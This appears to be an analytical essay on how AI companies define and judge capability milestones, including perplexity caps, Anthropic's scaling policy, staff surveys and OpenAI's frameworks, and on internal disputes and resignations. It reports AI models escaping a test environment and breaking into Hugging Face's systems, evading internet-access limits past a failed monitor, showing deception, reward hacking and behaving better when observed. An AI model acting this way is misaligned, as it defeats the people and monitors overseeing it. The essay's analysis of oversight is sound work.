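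Kaplan's main objection is that loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese technology site's account of his reply, gives the figures for OpenAI's models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of its base model | Capability score |
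|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. At the rate Anthropic's best models had been improving, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The differences were smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

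He also expects companies to game the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A developer near the limit could train its base model a little less on the kind of text in the test, or stop training early and make up the difference later.

His third objection is that a cap on the first stage would push companies to do more of the second, which has its own risks. A model trained on badly designed rewards may learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated tests found fewer signs of misalignment in its larger models, where scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the lower scores may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026)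 identifies another problem in the reply, that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train.

The reinforcement-learning objection is strong against using loss as the only limit, but weaker against the actual proposal, which includes other measurements. Pachocki himself lists the failure to capture gains from reasoning as a weakness of perplexity. Kaplan's examples also come from a period when OpenAI's base models barely improved. Mowshowitz points out that the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, score almost the same, and that scores have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A cap would be more restrictive now than in 2024.

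In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tries to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, because companies would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, Kaplan is right that capabilities would keep improving under a cap, but halving the speed of progress would still give safety researchers considerably more time.

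Even if the chief scientists shared data, they would face a more basic difficulty, because a lower perplexity does not always go with more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this for language models. For example, two models might answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right. The other gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 10% on the last, so it gets nine right. The second model has the lower perplexity, about 1.3 against 1.7, because its confidence on nine questions outweighs the mistake. Averages over huge amounts of text hide most such cases, but two models with similar perplexities could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

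Kaplan would combine several checks instead of relying on one number:

- scores on capability tests after all training is complete;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring;
- tracking of how much AI speeds up research;
- outside auditors who work inside the company;
- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to develop its successor.

This covers more of the danger than perplexity does, but rivals would find it harder to verify, and Kaplan has not quantified any of it either. He and Pachocki both want developers to slow down at some point until their safeguards catch up, but they disagree about how to recognise that point.

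### What a published milestone commits a company to

Published milestones are good evidence of what a company plans around. OpenAI described automated research as its main research programme, set a date, and then reported heavy spending on agents. Publishing its perplexity figures also helped competitors, which a company would hardly accept for a measure it didn't take seriously.

These intermediate milestones are poor evidence of what happens when a company misses one. OpenAI reported meeting its September 2026 target, and Altman had only called it "plausible", so a delay would have broken no promise. OpenAI can still decide what "researcher" means before its March 2028 target. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether missing it would change OpenAI's budget or leadership, or only the target date.

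These targets also don't include a plan for what to do once a company meets them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training because its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Between those two pauses, OpenAI announced the research intern and presented it as a success to build on. The announcement didn't give a level of automation at which the company would stop.

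## How companies decide whether a milestone is reached

People at an AI company who agree on the goal and the plan can still disagree about whether a model has reached a milestone, because they trust different evidence or want a different margin for error. AI companies have written procedures for settling these disagreements, and a few senior people usually make the final decision.

### From test results to a decision

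Anthropic sets out its steps in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report covering its models together. This is separate from a system card, which comes out with a new model and describes the tests on it. A risk report goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
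2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors.

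Anthropic's board and trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. The company needs their explicit approval only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports must be an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But someone who thinks Anthropic followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report. They can comment in step 2, and the comment will reach the board, but Anthropic does not promise to publish it.

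Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a panel of leaders from across the company, called the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall risk does not increase. People at OpenAI could therefore agree about their own model but disagree about a competitor's.

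In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It notes that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so staff may have to judge the same model twice.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in 2025, staff set an alert level below each dangerous capability level and test models against it. When a model reaches the alert level, they write a response plan, which goes to internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council. Before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous capability level, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

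### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic has used surveys of its own researchers to judge whether a model can automate AI research. In May 2025, it surveyed four researchers about Claude Opus 4, in what it described as a new evaluation. Each spent more than two hours using the model on their own work, then estimated how much it raised their productivity and said whether it could completely automate the job of a junior machine-learning researcher. Anthropic would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half said yes and the median estimated productivity gain was below threefold. None of the four said yes, but Anthropic did not publish the median, so readers could check only the first condition.

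That survey supplemented other tests, including a set of automated research tasks on which Opus 4 scored 0.355, well below the 0.6 at which Anthropic would have looked more closely. By February 2026, models scored so high on most such tests that the results no longer ruled much out. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

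| Model | Staff asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 4 | Can it completely automate a junior researcher's work? | Nobody said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its harness and tools? | Five did not choose "unlikely" at first; after follow-up, 15 thought it unlikely and one had never directly answered |
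| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Can it replace an entry-level researcher now, or after three months' work on its harness? | One said it already could; four gave it a 50% chance after three months |

The Opus 4.6 survey is the best-documented case of Anthropic handling disagreement among survey participants. Staff contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely" and concluded that these participants had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different", and METR expected the company to correct the report.

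Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. METR found no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up was also unnecessary under the May 2025 rule, since five is less than half of 16.

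METR's more serious objection was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had believed the chance was 40%, the survey would have recorded unanimous agreement that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even though a safety team would want to prepare for a 40% chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

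The survey's wording may also have influenced people's answers. It said that their answers would help to rule the safety level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could make the model look less capable. But METR has also found that people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. In one experiment, people overestimated its effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026). These two biases would have opposite effects, and nobody knows which was larger.

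METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation.

Two months later, one of the 18 people Anthropic asked about Mythos Preview thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the safety tests, also reports that four gave a 50% chance. Among other weaknesses, it lists the model as worse than senior researchers at managing week-long tasks without help. In the system card, Anthropic followed the survey with excerpts showing where the model fell short of the company's scientists and engineers.

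Under the May 2025 rule, the answers about replacing a researcher would still have ruled out the threshold, but the productivity half of the rule might not have. In a separate survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four, which is above the old limit of three, The Decoder reported. Anthropic thinks the real gain was a bit lower, which is reasonable given METR's experiment. But if Anthropic discounts its staff's estimates when they are high, it has to explain why it relies on their judgment when they think a model is far from the threshold.

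### Two verdicts in two days

Anthropic changed the test in the July version of its policy. Under that version, the company counts the automated-research threshold as met if it determines either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better methods together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year, so doubling the pace would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

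In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. If the gain without acceleration is ninefold, a factor of 1.97 raises it to 76-fold and a factor of two raises it to 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to distinguish these gains.

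METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra compared her colleagues' wider report on acceleration with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Researchers at METR therefore disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, despite working from the same wording.

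The argument continued when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, dated November 9, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits of the estimate gave a factor of two or more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that these figures cannot rule out a doubling, so Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met.

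Mowshowitz and Anthropic use different default assumptions. In its May 2025 survey, Anthropic looked for evidence strong enough to rule out having reached the threshold. The July 2026 policy instead counts the threshold as met if Anthropic determines that it has been. When a third of the estimates are above the threshold, the first approach calls for precautions and the second may not. This difference matters more than whether the best estimate is 1.88 or 1.97.

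On November 10, a day after the system card, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold after all. The policy covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect", and Anthropic based its determination on future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card covered one existing model, so it does not contradict the prospectus.

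Acting on expectations is sensible, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic had acknowledged on November 2 that in the past it had recognized such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check a test result. Zinner points out that the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

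The declaration does not commit Anthropic to stop development. The policy calls for more ambitious security research, closer checks of the models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI will search for threats from people and AI systems. It also calls for an internal team that finds more ways around the safeguards than outsiders who earn rewards for doing so. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic judged in October that it had reached a related goal ahead of schedule. The company does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anyone at Anthropic who wanted to invoke that promise would have to argue about the progress of other companies, which keep much of their research secret.

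### How OpenAI held back its models

OpenAI found in 2026 that a model could pass the company's tests and still not be ready to use. In July it reported that it had given a few employees access to a model built for long-running tasks, then paused that access because the model failed in ways the tests had not caught. Staff use had in effect become another test, and employees were the first people exposed to the results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company used those failures to build new tests.

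After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safety framework was out of date and began to rewrite it. That month it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The decision was tactical, since OpenAI rejected one model but carried on with its plan, releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

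This case is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment standards can affect a release, because the company gave up a planned launch, but it is much weaker evidence of what those standards are. Jain's reported explanation doesn't include the threshold the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell. They also can't tell whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing it.

In November, OpenAI described a more formal procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

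Suppose reviewers have to decide whether employees may use a new model. The safety case might claim the model cannot do serious damage from inside the company's systems. OpenAI could support the claim with measures it already describes: frontier models are trained without live internet access, its strongest models keep testing the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A sceptical reviewer could ask what a model might do in 35 seconds, or whether models from the same company would overlook the same weaknesses. The reviewers would have to decide whether the answers were good enough.

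A safety case can cover dangers that nobody anticipated when writing a threshold, such as the failures OpenAI saw in July, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry use the same approach, and the company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

### Settling an argument with computing power

Many tactical disagreements are unrelated to thresholds. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Stratechery that his colleagues constantly discuss whether ChatGPT's success with consumers distracted the company from business products. He saw some truth in the complaint that OpenAI was late to AI agents, but he also saw value in having a billion users. He said that people can take almost any side of the argument and "they all have a point".

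Arguments like this can go on indefinitely, but computing power is limited, and using chips to generate videos leaves fewer to run business software. OpenAI cancelled its video product, Sora. Brockman explained that the company was short of computing power and could not prioritize entertainment over other work. He called such decisions painful but necessary for the company's mission.

The cancellation settled where the chips would go without requiring the two sides to agree. Brockman did not say who had objected, who made the final decision or whether anyone changed their mind. He described the aim as one AGI that people would use at home and at work, so from his point of view the dispute was about tactics. An employee who had joined to build creative tools might have seen the cancellation as a change of direction.

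Brockman gave another example from the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip. About a month before a deadline, an AI model had already improved the design, and the engineers could either study its changes or use the model to find more improvements. They looked for more improvements and studied the changes later, because automatic checks had shown that the design was correct. The choice was fairly easy because they trusted those checks, but nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model can replace a researcher.

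### Companies as their own judges

Critics object that AI companies judge themselves against thresholds they can rewrite. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In 2025 the first threshold was a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, which is roughly what Anthropic asked its staff about. By July 2026 the threshold was a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, or a doubling of progress. A critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees presenting the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

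Mowshowitz thinks that most of Anthropic's decisions are good but that the process depends on impressions. Each new model scores somewhat higher on tests of biology and hacking, and Anthropic decides that the model has not reached the next threshold. He asks what score would have changed the decision. If Anthropic does not answer that in advance, small increases could add up to a dangerous level without anyone objecting to a particular step.

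Companies can fairly defend revising their thresholds, because fixed thresholds would preserve any mistakes. METR had complained that ruling out full automation didn't address the danger of AI greatly speeding up research while people stayed in charge, and the July policy covers that possibility. Anthropic also publishes a log of changes, which its board must approve after consulting the trust. In November the company ruled that it had met its own threshold while it was listing on the stock market, which suggests it wasn't interested only in a clean record. But the ruling required no pause, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if meeting a threshold had serious consequences for the company.

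Outside testers provide a more independent check. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). For its study of acceleration, METR saw scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers.

Anthropic still controls some of what the testers may publish. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could veto the whole review, though it approved publication without redactions. In November, Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted a good deal. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes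 of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That danger is real, but it also gives a company a reason to withhold the evidence most relevant to whether it has reached the milestone.

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and its success should not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic says that since April the trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review itself. The policy also calls for a separate check, about once a year, of whether the company followed its procedures. The people who conduct it do not have to decide whether the verdicts were right.

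On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what they are supposed to check. The commitments are voluntary, and an auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient.

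Auditors could still learn much more than the public does. At Anthropic, for example, they could compare the five original survey answers with the messages that followed, and read the internal comments available to executives when they approved a risk report. It would be harder to find out about a researcher who had doubts but answered "unlikely" because colleagues seemed sure, or one who raised an objection in a meeting where nobody took notes.

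## Disputes over direction inside AI companies

One way to tell a tactical disagreement from a strategic one is whether the losing side would keep working on the same plan. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a model is safe enough for their colleagues to use. If the one who wanted to wait loses and then helps write the software that will monitor the model, the dispute was tactical, because she accepts the plan and thinks her colleague misjudged one step. If she believes the company should not build the model's successor at all, the dispute is strategic, and no test of this model will satisfy her.

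A resignation is only limited evidence of a dispute over direction. People leave for unrelated reasons, and some who disagree stay for the salary, the shares or the hope of changing things from inside. Their own accounts of what would have changed their minds are usually better evidence.

No published source from inside an AI company appears to sort disagreements into tactical and strategic ones, so the distinction is one that outsiders apply. The closest wording is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls deciding early in his career that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He was explaining why he joined the field, not classifying arguments among staff. He also thinks the answers to the two questions affect each other, since careful work reduces the risk and so strengthens the case for building. An employee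 who doubts that the work is careful enough may therefore come to doubt the plan, and several disputes in 2026 developed that way.

### The founders' dispute over control, 2017–2018

By 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that the nonprofit needed far more money and discussed setting up a company to raise it, but they disagreed about who would control the company. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, show that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, replied that OpenAI existed partly to stop anyone from using AGI to become a dictator, so it should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become one.

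After the talks collapsed, Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and he left the board in February 2018. He describes these events as the founders' betrayal of a charity, and he later made that claim in court. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but the emails were written during the dispute, so they are better evidence of what it was about than either side's later statements.

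They all wanted to build AGI and feared that a rival would control it. They still disagreed over strategy, because neither side would work under the other's structure.

### The departures that led to Anthropic

The 2020 split was about OpenAI's direction as well as power and credit. These motives are hard to separate in a Wall Street Journal account, republished by To Vima, that is based on interviews with people at both companies.

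One early argument was about strategy. In 2017 an adviser Dario Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies and eventually deal with governments on their behalf. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to countries such as Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting. OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, and he stayed.

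After Musk left, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever were not in charge, and Sam Altman promised him this. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told them they could fire Altman if he did the job badly. Later, as research director, Amodei kept Brockman off the language-model project that produced the GPT series, although Altman lobbied for Brockman.

In November 2019 Altman tried something like a rule for tactical disagreement. He agreed to make Amodei vice president of research and told the board that Amodei would not disparage projects that he doubted but others wanted to pursue. The arrangement lasted a few months before Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. Both denied it.

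At the end of 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. In a long memo he contrasted "market" companies, which sell useful products, with "public-good" companies, which research the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. He, Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues then left.

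Two sides could in principle bargain over a percentage, but Amodei's demand to bypass Altman suggests he no longer trusted the people he would have bargained with. His new company also went on to build and sell leading models, and by 2026 both companies were preparing to go public.

### The November 2023 board crisis

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman quit the same day and was at Altman's house the next morning, helping design a backup company called Phoenix, according to Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, publicly changed sides. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

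In September 2026 Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis came from interpersonal tensions the company had not dealt with early enough. He saw no direct link to ChatGPT's sudden success, though he thought everyone at OpenAI felt the weight of what they were building.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, describes a failure of oversight. She says Altman gave the board no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and misled it about the company's safety standards (Lazzaro, 2024). Directors can't judge whether a product is safe when they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, however well they get on.

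Both accounts may be partly right. The Journal's history supports Brockman's account, because it describes the same few people quarrelling over promises and credit since 2018. But a quarrel over whether someone told the truth is also interpersonal, so his description doesn't contradict Toner's. Each has a personal stake in the story, since Brockman resigned in protest and Toner lost her board seat. Her account is more specific, and others could check it against the board's records.

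### Departures in 2024 and 2025

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month.

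Arguments about how many chips a team gets are usually tactical, but Leike's became strategic when he decided that the shortage reflected the company's priorities. Sutskever, who left the same week, gave no sign of a dispute in his farewell. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, and then founded a competitor.

Miles Brundage left that October, and OpenAI disbanded his team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Brundage thought neither was ready. He said he left partly because he wanted to publish more freely.

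Yann LeCun left Meta over research methods. He had argued for years that larger language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that researchers should build "world models", systems that learn how their physical surroundings behave. In 2025 Meta spent heavily on language models and put a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving after 12 years to start a company around his own approach, with Meta as a partner.

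That dispute was about means, but it was strategic by the test because LeCun would not keep working on Meta's plan. It ended fairly peacefully because both plans could go ahead. Leaving is a much weaker remedy for someone who thinks nobody should go ahead, as the next large dispute showed.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and was leaving the industry.

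The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Five days later, in *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) reported 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had drawn.

Coxon said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He called this a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. In his view, people should not decide this in a company's internal chats, and anyone who wants to rush the work of making AI safe should first be far more certain that no safer path exists.

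Anthropic had given a similar reason in February for dropping its commitment to pause alone. That reason is much weaker if rivals can agree to slow down together. Coxon was optimistic about agreements among American companies, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had made such agreements easier to reach. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought doing so might take costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

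Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The estimate is his personal judgment, since there are no past cases to base it on, but it matters that the person leading this work published it under his own name.

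Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap where everyone involved seems to believe in the danger but nobody thinks they can stop alone. Coxon and Hubinger drew opposite conclusions from similar beliefs. Hubinger is not a clear case under the test, because he kept working on Anthropic's plan while publicly doubting that it would succeed. That September he also wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

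Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo, who concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts. That is mostly right, but the two men seem to disagree about whether rivals would honour an agreement to slow down, which is also a question of fact.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for more than three years, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

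Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, finding problems as people use it, and improving the safeguards. He argued that trial and error more or less guarantees some errors, and that errors do more harm as models become more powerful. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI improved its security. Then a model in training got around the limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. Robinson pointed out that engineers design nuclear power stations with several layers of protection, so that one worker's mistake or one broken part need not cause a disaster.

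He wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. That would delay the next generation of models for as long as the science takes.

According to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, OpenAI answered that it was working with more outside evaluators, monitoring models earlier in training, and pausing training or holding models back when necessary. These are real precautions, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September. But Robinson complained about a culture that starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and a company can add precautions without changing its culture.

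A writer at Talking Points Memo trusts Robinson more than most insiders because he joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both AI's promoters and predictions of doom. Three years later he could no longer rule out catastrophe, and he wanted governments to regulate advanced AI as they regulate aviation or nuclear power. The writer also warns that anyone who spends three years at a company tends to absorb its assumptions. Robinson is not a programmer, so his account is more informative about how OpenAI makes decisions than about what its models can do.

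### Staff organise across companies

Coxon's posts made public an argument that staff had been having for months. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. When Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that he had said "what we've all been saying". Workers at several companies then talked in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place.

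Some of them also organised as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to win stronger safeguards and help workers hold a company to its safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced it, asked people thinking of leaving to also consider what leverage they would have if they stayed. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind voiced their worries publicly the same week.

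The Times based its account on a dozen employees, and six people described the appeals to executives. That is good evidence that the appeals happened at more than one company. It doesn't show what share of the staff agreed, and people who thought the alarm was exaggerated had less reason to contact a reporter.

### What "slowing down" meant to the leaders

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly. He was persuaded because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal against its makers' wishes. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over many of the internet's computers.

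Amodei said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much from such weak models about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the common objection that nobody knows what to do with the time gained by slowing down.

His plan had three parts:

- Outside evaluators would get lasting, employee-like access to each company, much as some bank regulators work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
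- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly supported him. Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that pacing had been a major subject inside the company for weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But the people calling for a slowdown did not all want the same thing:

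| Who | What they wanted to slow |
|---|---|
| Coxon | Gains in capability, possibly through a temporary ban |
| Staff who appealed to executives | Development, with a pause until safeguards are ready |
| Amodei | The rate of gains in capability, while training continues |
| Altman | Development, if rival companies slow down too |
| Musk | Public release of new capabilities, since research was unlikely to slow |

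Musk's version of "pace the frontier" would leave the most capable models inside the companies, while Coxon was worried about building them at all. Like the term "AGI", the phrase therefore created some false agreement, because an employee and a chief executive could both endorse it and still disagree about whether to start the next training run.

The leaders had reasons not to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, and Chinese start-ups had competitive models. Two people told the Times that both companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause together. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

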